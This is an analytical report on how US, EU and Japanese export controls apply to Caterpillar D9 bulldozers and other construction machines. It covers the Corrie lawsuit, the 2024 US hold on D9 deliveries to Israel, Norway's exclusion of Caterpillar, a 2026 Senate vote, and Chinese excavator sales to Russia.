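The most specific classification of the plain D9 comes from a reader's comment on a law blog. In the post, *Ninth Circuit Bulldozes the Arms Export Control Act*, Burns (2007) doubted that the plain machine was a defence article, since Caterpillar made no military version of it. Steve Shriber replied in the comments that the plain machine falls under Commerce entry 2B999.h.2, while the Israeli kit and the finished armoured machine are on the State Department's list.

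Shriber is probably right about the plain D9. Florida International University's *List of ECCNs Subject to Part 744 Regulations* lists 2B999.h.2 as "Large earth-moving equipment used in the mining industry". The D9 is very large and mines use it, but the entry sets no minimum size, and Shriber cited no official ruling. His claim about the kit is too broad, because a year later the 2008 rule put protective cabs on the Commerce list and described them as already belonging there. His view of the finished machine fits today's paragraph (e) fairly well.

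An entry such as 2B999 normally makes little difference to an exporter. The similar entry 0B999, which also covers "specific processing equipment", requires a licence only for exports to North Korea and Iraq, and 2B999 appears to work the same way. The 2B999 entry matters for the D9 mainly because of a separate rule about military buyers.

### Military end-use rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security widened the US military end-use rule in April 2020, effective 29 June. Until then, the rule had applied in China only to military end uses. The bureau extended it to military end users, who include the armed forces, the national police, intelligence services and anyone whose work is intended to support military end uses.

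The bureau also broadened "military end use" to cover any item that supports or contributes to the operation, maintenance, repair, development or production of military equipment. It added more entries, including 2B999, to the list of items that the rule covers. Officials review licence applications under a presumption of denial.

If the plain D9 belongs in 2B999, a dealer can sell one without a licence to a Chinese quarry but not to the Chinese army, even to level the ground for a barracks. If the D9 is EAR99, this rule does not stop the sale to the army, because for China it covers only listed entries. Whether the Chinese army may buy a D9 could therefore depend on what "large" means in an entry about mining equipment.

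The distinction no longer matters much for exports to Russia. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export anything on the Commerce Control List there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Sanctions Against Russian Industry Sectors Under the Export Administration Regulations* adds licence requirements for goods that are not on the list, identifying them by customs code.

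The European Union's Article 4 covers any unlisted dual-use item but a narrower set of uses. The destination must be under an arms embargo, and the exporter must either know of the military end-use or have been notified of it by the authorities. "Military end-use" here mainly means building the item into listed military equipment, or using it as production or test equipment to develop, make or maintain such equipment.

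An army that digs trenches with an ordinary bulldozer does neither. If the army armours the bulldozer, the machine arguably becomes part of a piece of military equipment, although it would be nearly all of that equipment. The American rule avoids this difficulty by covering military users whatever they do with the machine. Israel is not under an EU arms embargo, so the European control would not apply to a sale there. Russia is under one, and China's case is less certain because the EU's embargo on it rests on a political declaration from 1989.

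### Five versions of the D9

The table shows how the American rules apply to a complete D9 leaving the United States, assuming the buyer is not on the Entity List or under any similar restriction. "VII" refers to the State Department's list, and the other entries are on the Commerce list.

| Version | Most likely entry | Licence for Israel? | Licence for China? | Licence for Russia? | Main uncertainty |
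|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2B999.h.2 | No | Only for a military user or use | Yes | If it is EAR99, the military end-use rule does not cover a sale to the Chinese army |
| Protective cab | 0A617.y.1 | No | Yes | Yes | A fully armoured cab may move it to 0A606.a or VII(e), and then Israel needs a licence too |
| Heavier armour, to level III or better | VII(e) | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the design is not for close support of troops, it may be 0A606.a, or even 0A617.y.1 |
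| Weapon mount, but no weapon or armour | 0A606.a | Yes | Yes | Yes | A fitted weapon, or a design for firing ammunition above .50 calibre, moves it to VII(b) |
| Remote control, but no armour | 2B999.h.2 with a factory mining system; 0A617.y.1 with a military one | No | Mining system: only for a military user or use. Military system: yes | Yes | Cameras, other sensors and radios may have entries of their own |

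The modifications change the licence requirement most for sales to Israel. Sales to Russia need a licence in every row, and sales to China need one as soon as the machine has a military design. A sale to Israel can go from needing no licence to needing one from the State Department, depending on whether the cab is judged to be fully armoured. An exporter in doubt can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination, a formal ruling on which department's rules apply.

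The effect of a "yes" in the table also depends on the buyer, because the State Department regularly licenses munitions exports to Israel but has a policy of refusing them to China and Russia. Even where the table has a "no", the US government must separately approve the purchase if American military aid pays for the bulldozer.

### Armour fitted in the buyer's country

These entries apply to an item as it leaves the United States. As Shriber said in his reply to Burns, the D9 could be a commercial item when exported and a military one by the time it was used. When an Israeli depot fits Israeli armour to a plain D9, every part with a military classification is designed, made and used in Israel, so the American list never applies to the armour.

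American export rules also apply to some goods made abroad. Entry 0A919 covers military goods made outside the United States if they contain more than a set share of American 600-series content, and a foreign country could need American permission to re-export them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, that share is 25 per cent for most destinations and zero for countries under an American arms embargo. Under the entry's text in the eCFR, a foreign product can also be covered if it contains certain American infrared cameras or was made using American 600-series technology.

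The plain American D9 accounts for most of the cost of an armoured one, but it adds nothing to this calculation because it is not in the 600 series. An American protective cab would count, although it costs far less. As a US product, the tractor is still subject to American re-export rules. Those rules would matter if Israel wanted to pass it on to China, but they do not prevent Israel from armouring it and using it at home.

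American engineers could also need State Department approval to help a foreign company design or modify a defence article, even if they did all the work abroad. But the D9R's armour was an Israeli design, so there was probably no American assistance to license unless Caterpillar's own engineers gave technical help.

The control on protective cabs therefore works best against a buyer that has bulldozers but lacks the workshops to armour them well. Paragraph .y requires a licence, on regional stability grounds, for exports to China, Russia and Venezuela. China and Russia have large arms industries and can make their own cabs, so an American refusal is likely to seriously hinder only Venezuela.

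## US supply of D9 bulldozers to Israel, 2001 to 2026

Under the export lists, an American company can probably ship a plain D9 to Israel without a licence. Yet in 2024 the US government reportedly blocked the shipment of more than 130 of them. It could do this without relying on export licensing because it pays for Israel's D9s and, at least in recent years, has also acted as the seller.

A government that uses Foreign Military Sales buys from the US government rather than from the manufacturer. It sends a request to Washington, and US officials reply with a Letter of Offer and Acceptance. Once the buyer has signed the letter and paid a deposit, the Pentagon buys the goods under its usual contracting rules and passes them on. Foreign Military Financing, a form of US aid, can pay for these purchases. A few countries, including Israel, may also spend this aid on contracts they sign directly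 with American companies.

Every letter of offer and acceptance has the same standard terms. DSCU's *LOA Standard Terms and Conditions* (2024), a textbook chapter from the Pentagon's school for arms-sales staff, reproduces them with a commentary. The buyer may use the goods only for certain purposes, such as internal security and legitimate self-defence, and may not modify them without American consent. The United States may check reports of any other use. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2020) describes Golden Sentry, the Pentagon's programme for monitoring goods after delivery.

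Israel therefore needs American consent to armour a D9 bought through Foreign Military Sales, even though the export lists do not cover Israeli-made armour. The US government has presumably given that consent, since it has known about the armour for decades and bought some for its own D9s. In principle it could refuse consent for future purchases, so the sales contract gives it more power over the conversion than the export lists do.

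In 2001 the Pentagon approved financing for Israel to buy fifty D9s. American financing later decided a lawsuit against Caterpillar.

### Corrie v. Caterpillar

On 16 March 2003 an Israeli armoured bulldozer killed Rachel Corrie, a 23-year-old American activist, in Rafah in the Gaza Strip. *The Political Question Doctrine in the Ninth Circuit* (Maalouf, 2014) describes Corrie standing in a bright jacket between the machine and a Palestinian physician's home that soldiers were preparing to demolish. An Israeli court ruled in 2012 that the death was an accident.

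Corrie's family sued Caterpillar in federal court in Washington State in March 2005, together with Palestinians whose relatives were killed or injured when D9s demolished their homes. Their seven claims included war crimes, extrajudicial killing, wrongful death and negligence. The trial court dismissed the case that November. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 17 September 2007 and refused a rehearing in January 2009.

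The appeals court relied on the political question doctrine, under which judges leave some decisions to the president and Congress. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court listed six signs that a case raises a political question, any one of which is enough for a court to dismiss the case.

The complaint against Caterpillar did not mention that the United States had paid for the bulldozers. A judge deciding whether a complaint states a valid claim normally looks only at the complaint. But the Ninth Circuit held that the political question doctrine limits a court's power to hear a case, so the judges could consider outside evidence, including evidence of the American payments.

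The court then reasoned that every claim depended on the premise that "Caterpillar should not have sold its bulldozers" to the Israeli army. Congress had created the financing programme and the executive had chosen to spend the money on these machines, so a ruling against Caterpillar would have meant that the government was wrong to pay for them. The court found four of the six signs of a political question: the Constitution gives foreign relations to the other two branches, a trial would show those branches a lack of respect, it would question a decision they had already made, and it might embarrass the country abroad.

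The court did not decide whether Caterpillar had helped anyone commit a war crime. Maria LaHood, a lawyer at the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represented the families, objected that the law forbids aiding war crimes "regardless of who's footing the bill".

Maalouf argues that the court could have heard the case as an ordinary claim for damages, without judging foreign policy. Her best precedent is *Koohi v. United States* (1992), which arose after an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The Ninth Circuit held that the political question doctrine did not bar that case, partly because the plaintiffs sought only money, although it dismissed their claims on other grounds. If judges can examine a naval officer's decision in a war zone, it seems odd that they cannot examine a company's sale of bulldozers.

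But the two cases differ in a way that helps Caterpillar. The Koohi families complained about how a crew had operated a ship and about defects in its equipment, and a court could agree with them without saying that the United States should have stayed out of the Gulf. The Corrie family complained about a sale that the government had approved and paid for, so a ruling for them would have questioned the government's decision. A narrower claim, such as that Caterpillar had negligently failed to warn or train the buyer, might have avoided part of this problem.

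The ruling depended heavily on US government financing, so a company that sells a machine abroad without government money could still face a trial. Opinio Juris' *Corporate Conduct Protected by Political Question Doctrine* (2007), a post on an international law blog, left open whether a company could use the same defence when the US government had a less obvious part in the sale.

The doctrine also protects the government itself. In July 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit that sought to stop the president and senior officials from giving Israel military, diplomatic and financial support (*Def. for Children Int'l-Palestine v. Biden*, 2024).

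### Whether a plain D9 is a defence article

The day after the Corrie ruling, Burns, the lawyer who doubted that a factory D9 was a defence article, argued that if it was not one, the court should not have relied on the Arms Export Control Act to dismiss the case. The section of the act that authorises the financing covers only defence articles and services, along with design and construction services, so the financing would have had no proper basis in the act. If a factory D9 is a defence article, Burns argued, Caterpillar cannot export one without a licence.

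Steve Shriber replied in the comments that the act defines a defence article more broadly than the munitions list does. The act's definition covers weapons and other implements of war, any equipment, supply or goods "used for the purposes of making military sales", and the machinery and materials needed to make, repair, transport or operate a listed article. Shriber added that most military equipment contains many commercial parts, so financing that excluded everything on the Commerce Department's list could not pay for a complete F-16.

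Shriber has the stronger argument, although the wording he relies on is nearly circular. If goods count as defence articles because the government uses them to make military sales, officials can make a bulldozer a defence article by deciding to sell it through a military sale.

The government later took much the same view. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FMS FAQs* (2021), guidance that several agencies wrote together, goods exported through Foreign Military Sales are defence articles under the act even if the munitions list does not describe them. This also removes Burns's dilemma, because a D9's status depends on the sale. The same machine can be a defence article when the Pentagon sells it to Israel and an ordinary commercial machine when a dealer sells it to a quarry. The guidance is not legally binding and covers only Foreign Military Sales, not every use of aid money,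 but it fits the wording of the act.

Burns conceded in the comments that the court could have found other reasons to dismiss the case. He also doubted that anyone could sue the government for financing the wrong kind of goods, because only taxpayers were directly injured and courts rarely let people sue as taxpayers. In practice, officials can decide what to finance with little risk of judicial review.

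### The hold on 134 bulldozers

After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the Israeli army used its D9s heavily in Gaza. In November 2024, two anonymous Israeli security sources said in Ynet's *D9 bulldozer shipment stalled by US embargo, leaving Israeli soldiers exposed* that Israel had ordered and paid for 134 new D9s, but the State Department had not approved the export. Ynet attributed the hold to American protests over the use of D9s to flatten buildings in Gaza.

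Accounts of when the hold began differ by several months:

- The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Caterpillar Inc. from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2025), written for Norway's state investment fund, dates it only to 2024 but cites a Politico report from 15 May of that year.
- Ynet wrote in November that the Biden administration had frozen deliveries for several months.
- Dawn's *US freezes delivery of bulldozers to Israel over Gaza home demolitions* (2024), which relayed an Israeli newspaper report on 11 November, described the freeze as recent.
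- JNS's *US partially lifts arms embargo on Israel*, taken from the newspaper Israel Hayom, connects it with a temporary halt to weapons deliveries in October.

The end of the hold is clearer than its start. The White House lifted the hold on all 134 machines on 25 January 2025, five days after Donald Trump took office, according to Ynet's *White House lifts embargo on sending heavy bombs, D9 bulldozers to Israel* (2025). The sources in the JNS report described a release of about 70 of 130 machines, which came out of talks with American officials connected to the hostage deal. The hold therefore lasted between three and eight months.

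Caterpillar's account raises doubt about exactly what Washington was holding back. On 19 November 2024, its managers told the Council on Ethics that they knew of no moratorium. They said they had noticed only that no new orders were coming through Foreign Military Sales, and that they had no D9 deliveries under way or planned in that programme.

Both accounts could be true. Israel can sign a letter and pay before the Pentagon orders anything from the manufacturer, so the 134 bulldozers may not have been built. That would explain why the first ones took so long to arrive after the White House lifted the hold. On 28 May 2025 Caterpillar told the Council that it had a new order through the programme and that deliveries were due to begin in the coming months. A ship carrying D9s reached Haifa six weeks later, and Ynet's *'Largest logistics operation in history'* identified its cargo as equipment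 that the Biden administration had frozen.

### The legal power behind the hold

None of these accounts identifies the law that officials used. Ynet's sources referred to export approval from the State Department, and the Council on Ethics referred to temporary measures linked to export licences. But officials probably did not refuse an ordinary export licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, goods sold through Foreign Military Sales need no licence from the State or Commerce Department, because the Letter of Offer and Acceptance authorises the export. A direct sale by Caterpillar would probably not have needed a licence either.

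As the seller, the US government had several other ways to stop the bulldozers. Officials could refuse to sign a letter of offer or delay signing it. After both sides have signed, the standard terms let the United States suspend or cancel all or part of the sale before delivery if the national interest requires it in "unusual and compelling circumstances". The US government must then pay its suppliers' costs of ending their contracts. Under the same terms, stopping deliveries does not by itself suspend the agreement, so officials may have been able to hold up the machines without announcing a decision. If Israel had signed its own contract with Caterpillar, the Pentagon could have withheld the aid money.

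Most likely, the State Department, which supervises Foreign Military Sales, did not approve the next step, and the Israeli sources called the missing approval an export approval. Whatever the exact procedure, the US government could hold back an apparently unlisted machine because it was selling the machine or paying for it. It could not have held back a D9 in this way if a private contractor in Israel had bought it from a dealer, and the Israeli army was renting engineering machines from private contractors at the time.

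### The army's account and its critics

Israeli commanders told Ynet that D9s save soldiers' lives, often by leading a brigade's combat teams. On the northern border, the bulldozers clear dense thicket where Hezbollah hides bunkers and weapons. Army sources said that terrorists used the houses in Gaza and that demolishing them was "a necessity", but admitted that videos of American bulldozers knocking down homes did not help. The Times of Israel reported that the army also accuses Hamas of using civilians as human shields.

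The Council on Ethics accepted that some of the army's uses of the D9 may be lawful, but it objected to the scale and purpose of the demolitions. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying power from destroying property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. The Council concluded that the army had destroyed far more homes and civilian infrastructure in Gaza than military necessity could justify.

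The Council used United Nations figures for the West Bank and East Jerusalem, where the UN had recorded the demolition of 12,936 Palestinian properties since 2009, including more than 4,500 homes and 1,000 water and sewage facilities. About 10 per cent of the demolitions were punitive, and about 80 per cent were carried out because the property had no building permit. Israeli authorities reject about 90 per cent of Palestinian permit applications. In an advisory opinion of July 2024, the International Court of Justice found that neither punishment nor the lack of a permit justified the demolitions.

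These figures include demolitions with explosives and by civilian contractors, so they do not measure how much of the damage D9s did. The army's explanation of hidden bombs and enemy fighters may account for houses that soldiers flattened during battles in Gaza, but not for houses that the authorities demolished in the West Bank because the owners had no permits. Israel uses the same machine for both, so the United States could not withhold it for one purpose while supplying it for the other.

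### What the hold changed

The hold came when many of the army's D9s needed maintenance after months of heavy use in Gaza. The invasion of southern Lebanon in autumn 2024 also created new work for them. According to commanders, battalions had competed for D9s a year earlier.

The hold delayed the replacements but did not cause this wear. It is hard to judge how serious the shortage became, because nobody has published how many D9s the army had or how many were out of service. It is also unclear whether the hold covered spare parts for the old machines. A lack of parts would have affected the fleet much sooner than a lack of new machines.

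Security sources told Israel Hayom that the missing bulldozers could have significantly reduced the army's losses to explosive devices. This is plausible, since D9s clear such devices, but the evidence is weak. The sources wanted the machines released, and Ynet reported that the army struggled to connect the deaths of 21 soldiers in the Jabaliya operation with the number of D9s available there.

No source shows that the hold reduced the demolitions. Ynet expected it to delay a buffer zone one kilometre wide inside Gaza, where the army was levelling hundreds of buildings and farmland, but much of the area had already been razed. The army also used substitutes for the held bulldozers, renting machines, blowing up buildings with thousands of tons of explosives and, less often, bombing them from the air. Ynet described some of these methods as more expensive, so the hold may have raised the army's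 costs without reducing the number of demolitions.

Israel had little reason to change its conduct to get the bulldozers. Washington had imposed the hold quietly, and the reports disagree about its aim. Ynet linked it to the demolitions, while Israel Hayom described the October halt as leverage to get more supplies into Gaza. No report mentions a condition that Israel could have met to get the D9s released. After Trump won the election in November 2024, Israel could expect better terms from January, and the army prepared for the end of the hold. A longer hold with a public condition might have worked better, but this one is poor evidence for or against that.

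### The emergency sale of February 2025

On 28 February 2025 the Trump administration notified Congress of a separate D9 sale worth up to $295 million. *Arms Sales Notification* (2025), the official text in the Congressional Record, lists D9R and D9T bulldozers, spare parts, corrosion protection, manuals, inspections and support, all paid for with Foreign Military Financing. It lists no armour and classes none of the goods as "major defense equipment", a legal category for the most important weapons. It rates the sensitivity of their technology as "None".

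Congress normally has 15 days to review a sale to Israel. The secretary of state waived the review by declaring an emergency, on the grounds that Israel needed bulldozers and bombs too urgently to wait, in case fighting resumed in Gaza. Yet DSCA's *Israel* (2025), the announcement from the Pentagon agency that runs arms sales, estimated that bulldozer deliveries would begin in 2027, about two years later, so skipping a 15-day review could hardly matter for them. The emergency may have been real for the bombs in the same package, but for the D9s the waiver mainly avoided a debate.

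The held order and the new sale are easy to confuse because both involve roughly the same number of machines.

| | Order held in 2024 | Sale notified in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of D9s | 134 (Ynet) or about 130 (JNS) | 132, according to Senator Chris Van Hollen |
| Value | Several billion shekels, by Ynet's estimate | Up to $295 million, or about 1.1 billion shekels |
| Stage reached | Israel had ordered and paid, according to Ynet | Proposed sale |
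| Delivery | Dozens of machines in July 2025 | From 2027, by the Pentagon's estimate |

The evidence favours treating the held order and the sale announced in February as two purchases, but not conclusively. The best evidence for this is the delivery dates. The February notice also mentions three earlier related cases, and the held order could be one of them. However, the Council on Ethics treats the two as one purchase, because it cites the February announcement as the authorisation for deliveries to resume. The notice's number, 24-38, also supports a single purchase. It suggests that officials opened the file in 2024, since the numbers of the other Israeli sales in the same package begin with 25.

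If Van Hollen's number is right, the sale comes to at most $2.2 million per bulldozer, including parts and support.

### Norway's state fund excludes Caterpillar

The end of the hold led to a new review of whether Norway's state pension fund should own shares in Caterpillar. The fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, owned 1.23 per cent of the company at the end of 2024, a stake worth 24.4 billion kroner. It excludes companies for present or future risk, not to punish past conduct. The Council on Ethics, which advised the fund on which companies to exclude, had therefore dropped Caterpillar's case in 2024 because the deliveries had stopped. Once Caterpillar confirmed the new order, the Council took up the case again, and on 2 July 2025 it recommended exclusion.

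In its two meetings with the Council, Caterpillar argued that it had never sold these bulldozers directly to the Israeli army. It said that it sold them to the US government as civilian machines, that others armed and armoured them, and that it had difficulty tracking how customers used equipment after delivery. For sales through the US programme, it said it relied on the government's assessments, and it cited possible restrictions on deliveries as evidence that these assessments had real effects. The Council sent Caterpillar a draft of the recommendation in June and received no reply.

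Caterpillar's description is hard to reconcile with the Corrie ruling, in which the judges treated the case as being about the company's own sales to the Israeli army. Israel may have bought its earlier D9s directly from the company and the later ones through the Pentagon.

The Council agreed with Caterpillar that a maker of construction machinery usually cannot be held responsible for how its products are eventually used, because owners resell the machines many times and use them for many purposes, often years after they leave the factory. But it distinguished the D9s sold through Foreign Military Sales, because Caterpillar knew where they were going. The company confirmed that Israel was the only country to receive D9s that way, except possibly for a couple that went to Egypt. The Council also found that Caterpillar had taken no visible steps to prevent unlawful use.

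The board of Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, excluded Caterpillar, four Israeli banks and an Israeli holding company. The bank's *Decisions on exclusion* cites "an unacceptable risk" that the companies contribute to serious violations of people's rights in war and conflict. The board had not checked every part of the Council on Ethics' reasoning but considered the case well enough supported. It also rejected milder measures, such as using the fund's shareholder votes to press for change. The decision was published on 25 August 2025, according to the Council's *Observation and exclusion of companies*.

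The fund's stake was worth $2.1 billion at the end of June 2025, according to Asianet Newsable (2025), which also reported that the US government had raised the exclusion with Norway. A sale of that size may hurt a company's reputation, but other investors buy the shares and production continues. No source shows that Caterpillar changed how it sells D9s. Norway, however, changed its own procedure under interim guidelines described in the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*. The Council still passes information about companies to Norges Bank but no longer recommends exclusions.

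### The Senate vote of April 2026

Senators tried to block the $295 million sale despite the emergency waiver, and they still had time because deliveries were not due until 2027. On 15 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders forced a vote on a motion to take S.J.Res. 32, a resolution of disapproval, out of the Foreign Relations Committee. The motion failed by 40 votes to 59.

The debate appears in the Congressional Record's *Providing for Congressional Disapproval of the Proposed Foreign Military Sale* (2026). Van Hollen argued that no other equipment had done more to help Israel destroy civilian infrastructure in the West Bank, Gaza and now Lebanon, and reminded colleagues of Rachel Corrie. He and others called the machines "armored bulldozers", although the sale covers them before they are converted. Sanders and Van Hollen quoted Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, who had said two weeks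 earlier that Israel would destroy all homes in Lebanese villages near the border, as it had in parts of Gaza. Katz's statement was strong evidence that the 2024 hold had no lasting effect on Israeli policy.

Senator Tim Kaine distinguished offensive weapons from defensive ones. He noted that the president had notified Congress of 27 arms transfers to Israel during the current congressional term, and that senators had challenged only the six they considered offensive. He also argued that blocking a sale would not reduce American aid, because Israel would receive the same yearly allocation and could spend it on defensive weapons. His distinction works better for air-defence missiles than for bulldozers, which can be used both to protect soldiers from bombs and to demolish villages.

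James Risch, the Republican chairman of the committee, was the only senator to speak against the resolutions. He argued that passing them would encourage Iran, make the United States look unreliable and leave an ally exposed. He did not discuss how the Israeli army uses bulldozers.

Every Republican who voted opposed the resolution to block the bulldozer sale, as did seven Democrats (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate Republicans back Trump military sales to Israel*). Support had still grown since July 2025, when two similar attempts to block arms sales won only 24 and 27 votes. A second resolution that evening, to block the sale of 1,000-pound bombs, won 36 votes, slightly fewer than the bulldozer resolution. Four Democrats, Gary Peters, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Sheldon Whitehouse, voted to block the bulldozers but not the bombs (Senate Press Gallery floor log, 2026).

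Even with a Senate majority, the resolution would also have had to pass the House to stop the sale, and the president could have vetoed it. Overriding a veto would have required two-thirds of both chambers.

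## Construction machinery and the sanctions on Russia since 2022

The United States could hold back Israel's D9s because it was both selling them and paying for them. It has no such leverage over Russia, which buys its machines from whoever will sell. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and Japan restricted sales of ordinary, unarmoured construction machines to all buyers in Russia, military or civilian. These restrictions were much broader than any used in the Israeli case.

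A ban like this avoids the hardest parts of American export law. Nobody has to decide whether a cab is fully armoured, and the military end-use rule hardly matters when civilian buyers need a licence too. The ban also covers machines that need no conversion, such as an excavator, which can dig trenches unmodified. But a country can only block what its own companies supply, and companies in many countries make excavators, a problem that also arises with AI models.

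### The machines on the lists

Customs officers sort goods with the Harmonized System, an international scheme of six-digit codes. A tracked bulldozer such as the D9 has the code 842911, and other bulldozers, mostly wheeled ones, have 842919. Front-end loaders have 842951, excavators whose upper body turns a full circle have 842952, and backhoes, trenchers and other diggers share 842959. The American and European bans use these codes and set no threshold for engine power or price.

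The United States began with the less common machines. From 9 May 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send goods under 205 more codes to Russia, and its policy was to refuse licences except on health, safety or humanitarian grounds. These codes covered wheeled bulldozers, backhoes and trenchers, but not tracked bulldozers, front-end loaders or full-circle excavators. This selection makes little military sense, but the bureau said it wanted to align its controls with the EU's, so the EU had probably listed the same codes by then.

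The more common machines came under control a year after the invasion, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2023) added 322 codes, effective 24 February 2023. These covered all three missing types, as well as graders and scrapers. Before that date, a plain D9 sold to a Russian quarry needed a licence if it belonged in entry 2B999 but probably not if it was EAR99. Afterwards it needed one in either case.

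Under the same rule, a machine's code now determines whether it is on the list, even if the exporter thinks the written description beside that code does not fit. Previously, the description determined this. The bureau admitted that the change might extend the controls to some extra goods, but officials can compare the code on an export declaration with the list, which is far easier than working out what a designer intended.

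A day later, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/427* (2023) banned exports of the same main types and gave companies until 27 March 2023 to complete contracts signed before 26 February. National authorities can make a few exceptions, but they must refuse a permit when they have good cause to suspect a military use. In May 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued another rule with the same title as its earlier one. The new rule went further, listing every code in three chapters of the customs schedule, including chapter 84, which contains all the machines described here.

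Japan restricted bulldozers earlier. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Hagiuda (Excerpt)* (2022), the economy minister announced a ban on exporting trucks, dump trucks, bulldozers and other machinery to Russia from 17 June 2022. Prensa Latina's *Japan to ban heavy machinery exports to Russia* reported that the ban also covered excavators. Yet The Sun Daily's *Japan bans export of aircraft, drones, construction equipment to Russia* describes a further ban, effective 7 April 2023, that names hydraulic excavators and bulldozers. The 2022 order most likely covered only some types of each machine, as the first American list did.

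| Machine | Code | United States | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked bulldozer | 842911 | 24 February 2023 | 25 February 2023 | Some bulldozers from 17 June 2022, more from 7 April 2023 |
| Wheeled bulldozer | 842919 | 9 May 2022 | Earlier, probably by May 2022 | As above |
| Full-circle excavator | 842952 | 24 February 2023 | 25 February 2023 | Hydraulic excavators from 7 April 2023, some perhaps from June 2022 |
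| Backhoe, trencher and other diggers | 842959 | 9 May 2022 | Earlier, probably by May 2022 | Unclear |
| Front-end loader | 842951 | 24 February 2023 | 25 February 2023 | Unclear |

The American dates are those on which the customs-code rules took effect, and the later European date is that of the regulation.

### Chinese machines in the Russian market

The effect of the sanctions is hard to measure because comprehensive Russian customs data end in 2023. KSE (2026), a tracker from the Kyiv School of Economics, instead uses the exports to Russia that other countries report to UN Comtrade, the United Nations trade database. China had not yet reported its 2025 figures to Comtrade when the tracker came out in April 2026, so KSE took them from Chinese customs. The tracker covers high-priority military goods, not bulldozers, but anyone counting bulldozers faces the same gaps.

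Most of the figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Chinese trade data. According to a study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, China exported more than four times as many excavators to Russia in September 2022 as in September 2021. Exports stayed high through the winter and fell sharply after June 2023. Re:Russia (2023), which draws on the same study, reports that the September figure rose from about 450 tracked and wheeled excavators to almost 2,000.

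The Wall Street Journal compared longer periods and found that China sold Russia more than three times as many excavators in the first seven months of 2023 as in the same months of 2022, and almost twice as many front-end loaders (reported in RBC-Ukraine, 2023). This probably exaggerates the trend a little, because the early months of 2022 included the shock of the invasion. The Atlantic Council's comparison with September 2021 does not have this problem.

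These increases started before most of the bans. In September 2022 the United States and the EU were still five months away from listing full-circle excavators or front-end loaders by customs code, so the Chinese surge cannot have been a response to those listings. Western manufacturers had begun leaving Russia on their own, and Japan had already restricted some machines, so Russian buyers had reasons to buy from China. The army may also have needed more machines that autumn.

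By 2025 Chinese makers dominated the market for new machines. CTT Expo (2025), a Russian construction-equipment trade fair, analysed advertisements on Russia's largest sales sites and dealers' websites. In September 2025 Chinese brands made up 75.3 per cent of the new crawler excavators on offer. Their share of used ones was 26.1 per cent, much higher than a year earlier, probably because machines bought early in the war were reaching the second-hand market. Advertisements are a poor substitute for sales figures, since one machine may be advertised several times and a desirable one may sell before it is counted. Even so, Western brands made up at most a quarter of the new crawler excavators advertised, and they also had to compete with Russian brands.

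Broader trade data give no sign that China was withdrawing. Its total exports to Russia fell by 8.4 per cent in the first half of 2025, but *China-Russia trade in early 2025* (Kalwasiński, 2025) attributes the decline largely to a few kinds of goods, notably cars. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 32/2025* (2025), from a research institute at Finland's central bank, shows that exports of machinery and equipment rose over the same period. That category includes industrial robots and ovens as well as digging machinery, so it does not show how many excavators China sold in 2025, and the position in 2026 is even less certain.

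### Trenches in occupied Ukraine

These numbers do not cover how the machines were used after they crossed the border. The best evidence of military use is the Wall Street Journal's investigation, which found Chinese excavators and front-end loaders at the front. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians use Chinese vehicles to build defensive lines in occupied territories* (2023) summarises the same reporting, so it is not independent evidence. The reporting establishes that some Chinese machines dug fortifications, but not how many did or whether Russia had bought them during the surge or years before.

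The Atlantic Council analysis makes the larger claim, based on timing, that Chinese machines may have saved Russia from a catastrophic defeat. In August and September 2022 Ukrainian forces drove the Russians back, especially around Kharkiv, and the Russians began to build the Surovikin Line, a belt of trenches and other defences named after the general in charge. Chinese excavator exports jumped in the same weeks. Russia's civilian building season runs roughly from March to October, so builders would have had little use for so many new excavators in the winter. The fall in exports after Ukraine attacked in June 2023 also fits, since the main lines were in place by then.

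Joseph Webster, a co-author, told the Wall Street Journal that the timing was "not a coincidence". He is probably right that the army's demand contributed, but the timing has other explanations. Dealers who had lost Western suppliers would want to stock up before March, and might then have stopped ordering in the summer because they had too many machines. A machine that left a Chinese factory in September also took time to reach southern Ukraine. Machines already in Russia, including American, European and Japanese ones, could have started the digging sooner, while imports replaced them on civilian sites. In that case Chinese supply would still have helped the army, but counting Chinese machines at the front would understate how much.

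### Third countries and parallel imports

A Chinese company does not need to evade sanctions to sell a Chinese excavator to Russia. According to the Atlantic Council, Russia was getting the great majority of this Chinese support openly, through trade that no sanctions prohibited. Diversion through third countries matters mainly for machines and parts from the countries that imposed the bans.

American law covers re-exports, so a dealer in Kazakhstan needs a US licence to send an American bulldozer on to Russia. It also covers transfers between users inside Russia, although a Russian mine that gives its D9 to the army is unlikely to apply for a licence. The EU regulation of February 2023 banned the transit of dual-use goods and firearms across Russian territory, but not the transit of industrial goods such as bulldozers. A European machine sold to a buyer in Central Asia could therefore still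 travel through Russia, where it might be diverted.

The clearest statistical sign of diversion is in the trade in ball bearings, which are used in tanks and railway wagons. The Atlantic Council found that Chinese exports of bearings to Kyrgyzstan had risen by 2,492 per cent since 2021, while direct exports to Russia had risen by 345 per cent. Kyrgyzstan has no obvious use for so many bearings, and the Council reasonably concludes that most went on to Russia. Chinese excavators would be harder to disguise than bearings, and sellers could ship them to Russia directly.

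Governments have responded by monitoring the routes and listing companies. Comsure's *EU sanctions against Russia* (2023), a consultancy's copy of official guidance, describes an EU list of sanctioned industrial goods with unusual trade flows. METI's *Japan's Export and Import measures against Russia* reports 47 listed entities in third countries, including 25 in China and 8 in Turkey. Neither document connects these efforts to construction machines specifically.

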